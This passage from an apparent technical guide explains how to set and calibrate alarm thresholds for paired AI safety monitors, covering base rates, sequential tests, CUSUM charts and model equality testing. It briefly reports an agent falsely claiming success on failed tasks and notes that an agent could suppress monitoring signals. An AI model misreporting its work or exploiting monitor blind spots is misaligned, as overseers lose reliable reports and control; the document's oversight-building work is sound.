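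The same arithmetic is simpler with odds. The odds that a flag is true equal the odds of a problem before the flag, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false alarm rate. Here the initial odds are about 1 to 10,000, so the detection rate must be about 10,000 times the false alarm rate for a flag to be as likely to be true as false.

Existing tools can be far from such ratios. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates AI systems that check whether the citations in a paper are real. If 2% of citations are fabricated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer fabrications, but its figure is 9.3% because it raises far fewer false alarms. These figures imply that GPT-5.1's detection rate was only about twice its false alarm rate, and Gemini's about five times.

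This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain a much higher proportion of faulty cases than ordinary use does. If half the comparisons in a test involve a real problem, about 99% of flags from the trigger with 90% detection and 1% false alarms will be correct. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1, a popular accuracy measure, and reports the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate instead.

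### Weighing the two errors

A trigger can be worth using even if few of its flags are real problems. Reviewing 1,009 flags at ten minutes each takes about 168 hours, and whether finding 9 real problems justifies that work depends on how much harm they would have done. A trigger level can therefore be chosen by weighing that harm against the review time, using the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of a given divergence if there is a real problem, divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 10 means the observed gap is ten times as likely with a problem as without one.

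In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that flagging the comparisons with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest possible detection rate for any given false alarm rate. Flagging gaps of a certain size adds both detections and false alarms, so the best rule starts with the gaps that add the most detections per false alarm and stops at the permitted false alarm rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, includes a bell-curve example in which the best rule at a 5% false alarm rate flags every score above 1.65.

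The Neyman–Pearson lemma, as this result is known, shows which comparisons to flag first but not where to stop. The costs and the base rate, *p*, determine that. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the team should flag a comparison when:

likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a missed problem)

With 10 problems in 100,000 comparisons, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 9,999. If missing a problem is as bad as 1,000 needless reviews, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 10. A comparison at this trigger has about a 0.1% chance of involving a problem, but it is worth reviewing because a miss is so much worse than a needless review.

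To turn the ratio into points, the team needs to know how a real problem would change the gap. Suppose a fault makes B underrate suspicious sessions, raising the average gap from 4 points to 22, and that gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 with or without the fault. The likelihood ratio passes 10 at a gap of 17.6 points. A trigger at that level has a false alarm rate of 1.2% and a detection rate of 77%. The 15-point gap from the start of this example has a ratio of only 2.7, so it does not warrant a review. If missing a problem were only as bad as 100 reviews, the trigger would rise to 22.2 points, with 0.12% false alarms and 49% detection. Making problems ten times rarer would have the same effect.

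This method is hard to apply because teams seldom know how real problems are distributed, and a new kind of fault may not resemble the old ones. In practice, teams can instead use any score that tends to rise with real problems and set its trigger level from sound cases alone. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) does this for common machine-learning classifiers, choosing the threshold from ranked scores so that the false alarm rate stays under a cap with high probability. The detection rate then depends on how well the score separates real problems from sound cases.

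A team that worries more about missed problems than wasted work can instead set the miss rate, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does, and accept whatever false alarm rate follows. This requires a calibration set of known problems. If a team has 20 of them and wants to miss no more than 5% of problems on average, the conformal rule in reverse puts the trigger at the smallest divergence among the 20, and the team flags everything at or above it. If even one of those problems has a divergence typical of sound comparisons, the team could have to flag a large share of the sound comparisons too.

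### Starting from review capacity

Many teams cannot hire as many reviewers as a formula calls for, so they have to set the trigger by how many cases they can review. If reviewers can examine 200 of 100,000 cases a day, the trigger has to be at the level that only 0.2% of comparisons exceed. Nearly all comparisons are sound, so the false alarm rate is also about 0.2%. Pramod and colleagues formalise monitoring in this way, fixing a limit on the false alarm rate and maximising the detection rate within it. Their limit is 10%, which suits a benchmark but would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day in this example.

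How much extra review capacity improves detection depends on the monitor. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, the same detection system caught 26% of fraudulent sessions with a review budget of 1%, 44% with either 5% or 10%, and 69% with 20%.

When capacity fixes the trigger, the team can still use costs to check whether that capacity is adequate. In the bell-curve example, a capacity of 200 reviews a day sets the trigger at 21.3 points, and the team finds 5 or 6 of the 10 problems. With the cost-based trigger of 17.6 points, it would find about two more but need almost 1,000 extra reviews. If a missed problem really costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the team should add reviewers.

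A daily quota is riskier than a fixed trigger level. A team that always reviews the 200 largest gaps will review mostly trivial ones on a quiet day, and will still review only 200 when a faulty update has produced 5,000 abnormal ones. With a fixed level, the faulty update would overflow the queue, at least alerting the team that something had changed.

### What spoils a calibration

All these methods depend on calibration data that represent the comparisons to come. The easiest mistake is to choose a trigger and measure its performance on the same data. If a team sets the trigger at the largest divergence among 100 sound comparisons, it will find no false alarms in those 100. On new sound comparisons the rate will average about 1%, and it could well be 3%. Trying several scores and keeping the one that looks best overstates performance further. Teams can avoid these errors by using separate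 data to design the score, set the trigger and measure the result.

A second mistake is to count related comparisons as independent. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule engine maintenance. The monitor reads stretches of sensor data, each sharing 29 of its 30 engine cycles with the next. When the threshold was set as if the stretches were exchangeable, the monitor flagged 14.0% of clean stretches in one data set, against a target of 5%. This happened partly because of the overlap and partly because rejecting one stretch left the monitor with an outdated reference for judging the next. Calibrating on whole engine histories dealt with both problems, and the monitor then flagged 2.7% of clean stretches across the full test data. For AI agents, the equivalent is to calibrate on whole sessions, or on whole tasks if many sessions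 are near-copies of one another.

When a monitor can raise a flag at several steps in a session, the trigger level also depends on whether the false alarm rate is measured per step or per session. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per step becomes 40.1% per session if a session has ten independent steps. If the ten steps are dependent, the session rate can be anywhere between 5% and 50%. A team that compares A and B at every step should calibrate the trigger on the largest gap in each session.

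Running many tests at once also raises the overall false alarm rate. With 20 separate triggers, one for each type of misconduct, and a 1% false alarm rate for each, about 18% of sound sessions will set off at least one if the triggers are independent. Dividing the permitted rate by the number of triggers, known as the Bonferroni correction, brings the total back to 1% or less. Each trigger then has a permitted rate of 0.05% and needs at least 1,999 sound comparisons.

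An alternative is to control the share of flags that are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all *m* comparisons, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is no more than *k* × *q*/*m*, and flags those *k*. On average, at most a share *q* of the flags are false. Bates and colleagues prove that this still holds when all the p-values come from one calibration set. However, that set may have to be very large. Flagging 10 of 100,000 comparisons with *q* at 10% requires all ten p-values to be 0.00001 or less. With *n* sound comparisons in the calibration set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so *n* must be at least 99,999.

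Sharing a calibration set invalidates some other procedures, such as Fisher's combination test, which merges many p-values to check whether there is a problem anywhere in a batch. Bates and colleagues calculate that, when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. An unlucky calibration set makes every p-value in the batch too low or too high together, and the test counts this shared error as many separate pieces of evidence. Repeated checks of the same pair over time need different methods.

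Calibration can also fail because conditions change or the calibration set contains undetected problems. In Gao's test with planted instructions, triggers meant for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Undetected problems have the opposite effect and make the trigger too high. This is a serious risk with 999 comparisons, the minimum for a 0.1% rate, because the largest divergence becomes the trigger. At a base rate of 10 in 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that the 999 include a real problem. With 9,999 comparisons, the trigger is the 9,990th smallest divergence, and one or two undetected problems will hardly change it.

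### When no false alarms have occurred

If a team tests its trigger on new comparisons that are sound and sees no false alarms, it still needs an upper limit for the true false-alarm rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so the true rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

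*Agentic Commerce Bench* applies the rule to a detector that raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate pieces of reasoning, and reports a false-alarm rate of at most 3.8% instead of zero. For Mohammadi's 100 clean sessions, the rule gives 3%. The 3.6% quoted earlier is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is a little more cautious. A team would need about 33,000 sound comparisons with no false alarms to show that a trigger meets the 0.009% rate from the base-rate example. The rule applies only if the team fixed the trigger before looking at those comparisons.

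### "Trust or Escalate"

So far the trigger has applied to a measured divergence, but sometimes the second result is too expensive to obtain for every case. Human judgment is the usual example. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, devised a way to keep an AI judge's disagreement with humans below a chosen bound without asking humans about each new case. The judge decides which of two answers is better. If its confidence is too low, it abstains or passes the case to a stronger judge. The method works as follows:

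1. Choose the largest acceptable rate of disagreement with humans, α, and the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails, δ. Jung and colleagues set δ at 10%.
2. Collect a calibration set of cases with human verdicts. Their main experiments used about 400 to 500.
3. Measure the judge's confidence in each case. They prompted the judge up to five times, each time with a different set of sample human preferences, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. The higher average is the confidence.
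4. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Among the calibration cases that reach it, count how often the judge disagreed with humans.
5. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, at confidence 1 − δ, from the binomial distribution.
6. If this limit is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
7. For a chain of judges, calibrate each on the cases that the previous ones left undecided, and divide δ by the number of judges.

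The upper limit in step 5 separates this procedure from ordinary tuning. Suppose α is 10% and 100 calibration cases reach a threshold. If the judge disagreed with humans on 9 of them, the observed rate is below 10%, but the upper limit is about 14%, so the threshold fails. With 5 disagreements, the upper limit would be 9.1%, so the threshold would pass.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random splits of each data set into calibration and test cases. A split counted as a success if agreement with humans on the accepted test cases reached the target. Their chain ran from Mistral-7B, a small model, through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They also tried GPT-4 alone, setting the threshold at the lowest value where its observed disagreement was below α, without an upper limit.

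| Data | Target agreement | Success with the full method | Cases accepted | Success with GPT-4 and no upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 90.8% | 55.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena (conversations) | 85% | 91.0% | 63.2% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J (assistant answers) | 80% | 90.2% | 42.6% | 56.5% |

The last column shows that the threshold misses its target about half the time when people treat an observed error rate as the true one. The full method succeeded as often as intended, but left between 37% and 57% of cases undecided. These cases were often hard for people too. On a sample from Chatbot Arena, human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on undecided cases and 90.2% on accepted ones. The guarantee also held under a moderate change in conditions, with calibration and test cases drawn from different sets of AI models. The success rate stayed above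 90%, although the method accepted fewer cases at most targets.

### Problems and improvements found in 2026

Later tests were less favourable. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, reran the method with openly released judges and a target of 85% agreement. With one chain of judges, it met the target in about 90% of divisions on two data sets, but in only 73.6% on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. With another chain, it fell short on all four, with success rates between 37.0% and 74.0%.

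Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that a judge disagrees with humans less often when it is more confident. This did not always hold in their data. They trained a small neural network to estimate confidence from the judge's answers to many different prompts. This raised success on HH-RLHF to 51.6% and on TL;DR to 79.2% with the first chain, both still well below 90%.

Their explanation is probably incomplete. Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the risk of accepting a bad threshold below δ, even if disagreement rises and falls irregularly with confidence. An irregular pattern should only make the search stop too early and accept fewer cases. The choice of starting threshold may be a weak point. Hardly any calibration cases remain at the highest thresholds, and with α and δ both at 10%, a threshold with fewer than 22 cases fails the test even if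 none of them are disagreements. The search therefore has to start lower, and using the calibration data to pick the starting point would weaken the guarantee. Noise in the test sets may also account for some of the failures.

Confidence scores are even less reliable when a judge chooses among more than two answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Jin and colleagues' work, tested judges on sets of ten answers with a target of 81% agreement. Methods with a single threshold met the target in about 48% to 79% of divisions. Li and colleagues added a first stage that uses the conformal rule to build a shortlist that includes the human favourite at least 90% of the time. The judge then picks from the shortlist only if its preferred answer leads by a large enough margin. This two-stage method met the target in 90%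 to 97% of divisions and also accepted more cases. Its overall guarantee still depends on the assumption that the shortlist is more likely to contain the right answer when the margin is larger.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) argues that the original method is too cautious and rejects too many usable verdicts. With a target error rate of 10%, its rule adds 0.1 to a balance for each correct verdict above the threshold and subtracts 0.9 for each wrong one, then chooses the loosest threshold that leaves a balance of at least 1. The threshold with 9 errors in 100 cases, which failed under Jung and colleagues' rule, passes here with a balance of exactly 1. Across the paper's tests, the average error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the rule limits only the average over many calibration sets. An average so close to 10% implies that many individual calibrations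 exceeded it. For a team that will calibrate once and rely on the result for months, Jung and colleagues' stricter rule seems the better choice.

A chain of judges improves accuracy only if the later judges can correct the earlier ones. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which three cheap judges repeated nearly all of the most confident errors made by the first judge, JEV. A chain that started with JEV saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

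In safety monitoring, sound sessions dominate overall disagreement, just as they dominated the agreement rate of A and B. A monitor that passes everything with complete confidence could therefore satisfy any version of the method. A team adapting the method to monitors should set a separate limit for sessions with real problems, and it needs such sessions with human verdicts to calibrate that limit.

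## Watching for disagreement over time

The trigger levels so far apply to a single comparison, but a team that relies on monitors A and B will keep comparing them, for instance by testing every day whether their disagreement is abnormally high. If each daily test has a 1% false alarm rate and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance reaches 50% after 69 days and 97% after a year.

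Testing a running total each day causes a similar problem. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that ten tests of a growing data set, each at the 5% level, have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. That chance approaches 100% as testing continues.

The team could apply the Bonferroni correction across days. To keep the chance of a false alarm over a year to 1%, the daily rate must be about 0.0027%. Under the conformal rule, calibrating a trigger that strict takes about 36,500 sound days, or a century of data.

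### Requiring a difference to persist

A simpler remedy is to flag only when the difference lasts for *k* days in a row. If each day independently has a probability *p* of exceeding the trigger, the average wait for such a run is:

(*p*⁻ᵏ − 1) / (1 − *p*) days

With *p* at 1%, false alarms come every 100 days on average for *k* = 1 and every 10,100 days (about 28 years) for *k* = 2. If the daily test detects a large fault 60% of the time, raising *k* from 1 to 2 increases the average wait to catch it only from 1.7 days to 4.4. For a subtle fault detected only 10% of the time, the wait rises from 10 days to 110.

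These figures depend heavily on false alarms being independent from one day to the next. A batch of unusual tasks can raise disagreement for several days even when nothing is wrong. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another the next day, runs of two occur about every 400 days instead of every 10,100.

Aircraft use triggers of this kind. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, that measure its angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor had activated MCAS, software that pushes the nose down. In the revised design, pilots see an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 continuous seconds (FAA, 2022). Before the revision, the message worked only on aircraft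 with an optional gauge.

A separate check on the same two sensors has a lower limit. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the flight computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing based this limit on the sensors' mechanical and electrical tolerances and on the brief differences that normal airflow causes between the two sides. The message and the shutdown have different consequences, so it makes sense for them to have different triggers.

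A rule that requires continuous disagreement can miss an intermittent fault, because each brief agreement restarts the clock. Another check on the 737 MAX avoids this by using a counter that moves up and down and trips after a cumulative second of disagreement. It compares the commands that the two flight computers calculate for the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail. During test flights, a warning light came on because the computers were using different input data. Boeing's changes included having the standby computer use the other computer's data for these comparisons. Teams running AI monitors can likewise remove avoidable differences in input before tuning a trigger.

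### Adding up the evidence

Persistence rules discard information because a day just above the trigger counts the same as a day far above it. Sequential tests combine the evidence from every comparison. Suppose A and B normally disagree on 1% of sessions, slightly less than in the earlier example, and on 3% when something is wrong. A disagreement is 3%/1% = 3 times as likely with a problem as without one, and an agreement is 97%/99% ≈ 0.98 times as likely. The evidence starts at 1, and each disagreement multiplies it by 3 and each agreement by about 0.98.

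In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald turned this running likelihood ratio into the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT. The tester chooses a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, then continues until the evidence reaches one of two limits:

- flag a problem at (1 − β)/α or above
- declare the pair sound at β/(1 − α) or below

With α at 1% and β at 10%, the limits are 90 and about 0.1. The test takes about 240 comparisons on average if the pair is sound and about 320 if it is faulty. A test with a fixed number of comparisons would need 500 to 600 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer comparisons on average.

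The SPRT suits a one-off question, such as whether a new monitor can replace an old one. It is less suitable for continuous monitoring because it ends once the pair is judged sound. Restarting it each time brings back the original problem, since every round adds another chance of a false alarm.

Removing the lower limit solves this. The evidence is then an example of an e-process, a running total that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping point, provided the pair is sound. In the example, one more comparison of a sound pair multiplies the evidence by 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1 on average. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits how often such a quantity can grow large:

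P(evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 1%, the team flags the pair when the evidence reaches 100. At most 1% of sound pairs ever reach that level, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks. If more did, stopping when the evidence reached 100 would give sound pairs an average above 1, which is impossible.

To estimate how quickly the test flags a real problem, take the average change in the logarithm of the evidence when the disagreement rate is 3%:

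0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132 per comparison

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so the test needs roughly 4.61/0.0132 ≈ 350 comparisons. The average is closer to 380 because the last disagreement usually raises the evidence above 100. For the same reason, the actual chance of a false alarm is about 0.7%. Waiting times vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 280 comparisons.

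The test's speed depends on the guess that a problem raises disagreement to 3%, but its guarantee doesn't. If the true rate were 10%, the same test would need about 50 comparisons to raise a flag, and at 2% it would need about 2,300. The guarantee requires that the chance of a disagreement stay at or below 1% whatever the earlier results were. Near-copies of a task break this condition. If the monitors disagree on one task and it appears five times in a row, the evidence rises to 3⁵ = 243 and triggers a flag. Counting each task once avoids this.

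### Detecting a change that starts later

The e-process in the example is slow to react when a pair works well for a long time and then fails. While the pair works well, the evidence shrinks, typically to about 0.0001 after 1,000 comparisons. When a fault then appears, the evidence must make up that loss before it can approach 100.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does not let the total fall below zero:

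*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − *k*), starting from *W*₀ = 0

Here *S*ₜ is the latest measurement and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises a flag when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. For the 1% and 3% example, the natural increment is the logarithm of the multiplier, so a disagreement adds 1.10 to *W* and an agreement subtracts 0.02.

| Rule | False alarms in a sound pair | Average delay, fault present from the start | Average delay, fault after 1,000 sound comparisons |
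|---|---|---:|---:|
| E-process, flag at 100 | At most a 1% chance, ever | 380 | 1,080 |
| CUSUM, flag at 4.6 | One per 16,000 comparisons | 300 | 300 |
| CUSUM, flag at 7.75 | One per 365,000 comparisons | 540 | 540 |

The CUSUM reacts to late faults much faster, but it will eventually flag a sound pair, so its users set the average time between false alarms rather than the lifetime chance of one. At 1,000 sessions a day, a threshold of 4.6 gives a false alarm about every 16 days, and a threshold of 7.75 gives about one a year. The higher threshold makes false alarms 23 times rarer but less than doubles the detection delay. The CUSUM is usually the better choice for a pair that runs indefinitely.

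Mousist (2026), in *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, applied a CUSUM directly to disagreement. A small model estimated how much of each thermal satellite image showed water, cloud, land and three other classes. It answered six differently worded prompts per image. For each class, Mousist measured the typical difference between answers across the 15 pairs and standardised it against clean images. A separate CUSUM for each class, with an allowance of 0.25, then accumulated the result.

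To set the threshold, he simulated 2,000 sequences from clean training images, selected by scene so that overlapping patches of a scene stayed in the same sequence. He recorded the highest value that any of the six charts reached in each sequence and used the 95th percentile of these maxima, about 14.54. This gives a 5% chance of at least one false alarm across all six charts over the whole sequence, without assuming that the charts are independent.

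When he added increasingly strong stripes to the test images, the charts flagged ice and snow, land, and cloud shadow. The average error for ice and snow had risen from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points by the strongest level. The error for cloud rose from 12.8 to 15.0 points without an alarm. With increasing blur, the charts flagged five of the six classes, but the final error was higher in only four of them. The charts therefore detected changes in the model's consistency, which only partly matched changes in its accuracy.

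### Tests on AI agents

Most of the recent work on sequential alarms for AI agents watches a single monitor. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start with a verifier, a model that scores an agent's work after every step. They ask whether the scores so far look more like those of a failing session or a successful one. For each step, a simple classifier estimates *g*, the probability of success given the scores up to that point. If π is the share of successful sessions in the calibration data, the evidence of failure is:

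*M*ₜ = (1 − *g*)/*g* × π/(1 − π)

If 80% of sessions normally succeed and the estimated chance of success falls to 20%, the evidence is 4 × 4 = 16. With exact probabilities this would be an e-process, and a flag at 1/α would be valid. Because the classifiers only estimate the probabilities, E-valuator instead sets its limit by recording the highest evidence in each successful calibration session and applying the stricter form of the quantile rule to those maxima. A limit on the maximum covers every step of a session, however long it runs.

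Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a permitted false alarm rate of 40% gave these results:

| What the rule watches | How it sets the limit | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier's score | Taken at face value | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score | From calibration maxima | 12% | 36% |
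| Accumulated evidence | A variant of 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Accumulated evidence | From calibration maxima (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator detected the most failures among the rules that stayed within the permitted false alarm rate. The rule with 12% false alarms was well below the limit, so this comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of accumulating evidence. A 40% false alarm rate would be far too high for most safety monitoring. On mathematics problems with a 30% limit, E-valuator ended failing sessions after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

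*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared two versions of E-valuator with a single threshold on the raw score, calibrated over whole sequences. The tests covered mathematical reasoning, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and a set of harmful single replies. The simple threshold detected about as many mathematical errors as the calibrated version of E-valuator and usually flagged them earlier, about halfway through the solution. E-valuator detected more in the provoked conversations, but the simple threshold detected more among the single replies. The version of E-valuator that flags at 1/α exceeded its permitted false alarm rate on one model's solutions at limits of 5% and 10%, which shows the risk of treating estimated probabilities as exact.

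The two studies' findings on speed may be compatible. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* averages delay only over the failures a method detects, so a method that also catches difficult cases near the end looks slower. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With a 30% limit, detection on mathematics problems fell from over 90% to about 50% when the monitors used the model's own word probabilities instead of a specialised verifier's scores. A team should therefore try a well-calibrated simple threshold first and adopt a more complex method only if it detects more on the team's own data.

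*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) used a CUSUM to watch an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures. At each step, CURA combines six signals, including phrases such as "going in circles", the amount of text the agent writes, and how rarely it reaches a new screen. It adds them up with an allowance of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues chose the thresholds from successful runs alone, with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would stay within the limit.

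| Permitted false alarm rate | Threshold | Actual rate | Failures detected | Median warning before the end | Detected by a CUSUM on text length alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 42.7 | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps | 27% |
| 10% | 17.0 | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps | 34% |
| 20% | 5.5 | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps | 38% |

These figures come from the runs used to set the thresholds. On unseen runs, CURA detected 24%, 41% and 56% of failures. At the strictest limit, it was no better than counting the agent's output. It worked best on long, repetitive failures. At the 10% limit, it detected none of the five failures on document-editing and media-player tasks, which mostly ended quickly with a confident false claim. The agent was not trying to avoid detection, and Kumar and colleagues note that an agent with a reason to avoid it could suppress several of the signals with little effort.

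### Carrying the methods over to a pair

E-valuator and the thresholds in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* track one verifier's scores, and CURA tracks one agent's behaviour. Mousist's charts come closest to tracking a pair, although all six answers come from the same model. The mathematics applies equally well to a gap between monitors, but the calibration depends on whether the team monitors within a session or across sessions.

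Within a session, A and B both score every step, and the gap between their scores replaces the single score. The team can calibrate on the largest gap in each of several hundred sound sessions, as before, or on the highest CUSUM value in each. An alarm means the monitors disagree more than usual in this session.

Across sessions, each comparison gives a yes or no, as in the 1% and 3% example. Here the team has only one long sequence and cannot collect hundreds of comparable years, so it has to calculate the false alarm rate from a model or simulate it, as Mousist did. An alarm means that the relationship between A and B has changed, which may be because of either monitor, the agent, or the mix of tasks.

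A team that watches only total disagreement can miss a change in its direction. In the table of 10,000 sessions, A alone flagged 0.9% and B alone flagged 0.4%. If a fault reversed those figures, total disagreement would stay at 1.3%. The team should therefore run one e-process on the sessions that only A flags and another on those that only B flags. The average of two e-processes is also an e-process, so flagging when the average reaches 100 limits the overall false alarm rate to 1%.

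### When the baseline moves

All these guarantees assume that ordinary disagreement stays as it was during calibration. In the running example, the e-process assumes a rate of at most 1%. If the true ordinary rate is 1.3%, as it was for A and B, the lifetime chance of a false alarm rises from 0.7% to about 5%. Above roughly 1.8%, the evidence grows on average even though nothing is wrong, so a false alarm will eventually occur.

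In CURA, the false alarm rate at the old threshold tripled when a stronger model replaced the agent's planner. The signals still helped distinguish failures from successes, since a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success 72% of the time, compared with 83% before. But the threshold was wrong for the new agent, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that each new configuration needs recalibration on its own successful runs. They could identify those runs from benchmark scores, but in ordinary use somebody has to review a sample to establish which runs succeeded.

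A change in a monitor, such as the software upgrade in Mohammadi's rerun, has the same effect on disagreement as a change in the agent, and may happen without notice. To tell the two apart, a team can keep a fixed set of stored sessions and regularly rerun both monitors on it. If disagreement on the stored sessions rises by more than the monitors' usual self-disagreement, a monitor or its software has changed. If it rises only on new sessions, the agent or the tasks are more likely to have changed.

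After a known change, the team should reset the accumulated evidence and estimate the ordinary rate again. A precise estimate takes a lot of data. If the monitors disagree on 20 of 2,000 sessions that were reviewed and found sound, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 1.5%. Using 1.5% as the baseline protects against false alarms, but by the same rough calculation as before, a rise to 3% then takes about 780 comparisons to flag instead of 350. Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm, so a team that every month restarts an e-process with a 1% false-alarm limit can have up to a 12% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

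A self-updating baseline avoids repeated manual work, but it's hard to decide what should count as normal. ConfGuard, the engine-maintenance monitor from Arunkumar and colleagues, compares each new prediction of an engine's remaining life with the median of the last few it accepted, adjusted for the cycles since then. It leaves rejected predictions out of this history so that a detected attack cannot shift the baseline. The drawback is that the baseline can become outdated, as described earlier, so one rejection can lead to a run of them.

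Arunkumar and colleagues calibrate on whole engine histories. They replay clean histories with increasingly loose thresholds, letting each rejection affect later comparisons, and choose the tightest threshold that keeps the average share of flagged readings within the limit after correcting for the number of histories. The guarantee holds on average across engines, so the monitor could still flag a much larger share of readings on a particular engine.

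Adding every new comparison to the baseline would avoid such runs of rejections, but a fault that grows slowly could then raise the baseline along with the disagreement and never trigger a flag. A team that recalibrates on recent data right after an alarm takes the same risk, because that data may contain the fault. The team should first have reviewers check a random sample of the new sessions, including some on which A and B agree.

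## Comparing a model's output with a re-run

The monitors in the running example return verdicts and scores, but a customer who rents a language model usually receives only text. The customer can compare that text with the output of a trusted copy, but flagging every difference would cause false alarms, because two runs of the same model often produce different text.

### Why an honest re-run differs

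A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one, partly at random. The checker can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the program always pick the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). Alternatively, both runs can use the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

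The scores still vary slightly because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 at each step, rounds it to 1.00, and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A language model performs billions of such additions. Their order depends on the type of graphics processor (GPU), the software, and how many other customers' requests are in the same batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, the other requests can also affect which sub-networks a token reaches.

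These tiny differences matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores. One run may pick one token and the next run the other, and the two texts can diverge from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs. A check for exact equality would have flagged many of those runs although nothing was wrong.

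The same company showed that software with a fixed order of operations removes much of this variation, as long as the hardware and the rest of the software stay the same. The checker can then require an exact match. But hosts use different GPUs and write their own software, and customers want to compare hosts, so most checks have to allow for some variation even when a host is honest.

### Comparing two samples of text

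If outputs vary between runs, the checker can compare many at once. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether a sample of answers from a trusted copy and a sample from the host, collected with the same prompts, could have come from the same model. The test needs only the text of the answers, so it works without the host's scores or random seed.

Their measure of divergence is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a similarity between two answers to the same prompt, here the share of positions at which they have the same token or character. The MMD is the average similarity within the trusted sample, plus the average similarity within the host's sample, minus twice the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other:

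MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are answers from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the host, *k* is the similarity and E is the average. If both samples come from the same model, answers are as similar across the samples as within them, and the MMD differs from zero only by chance. If answers match at 40% of positions within each sample but 35% across them, the MMD is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10.

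The formula removes ordinary randomness the same way as the earlier one for monitors that disagree with themselves. For yes-or-no verdicts with flag probabilities *p* and *q*, the MMD is exactly 2(*p* − *q*)², which is twice the disagreement not due to noise.

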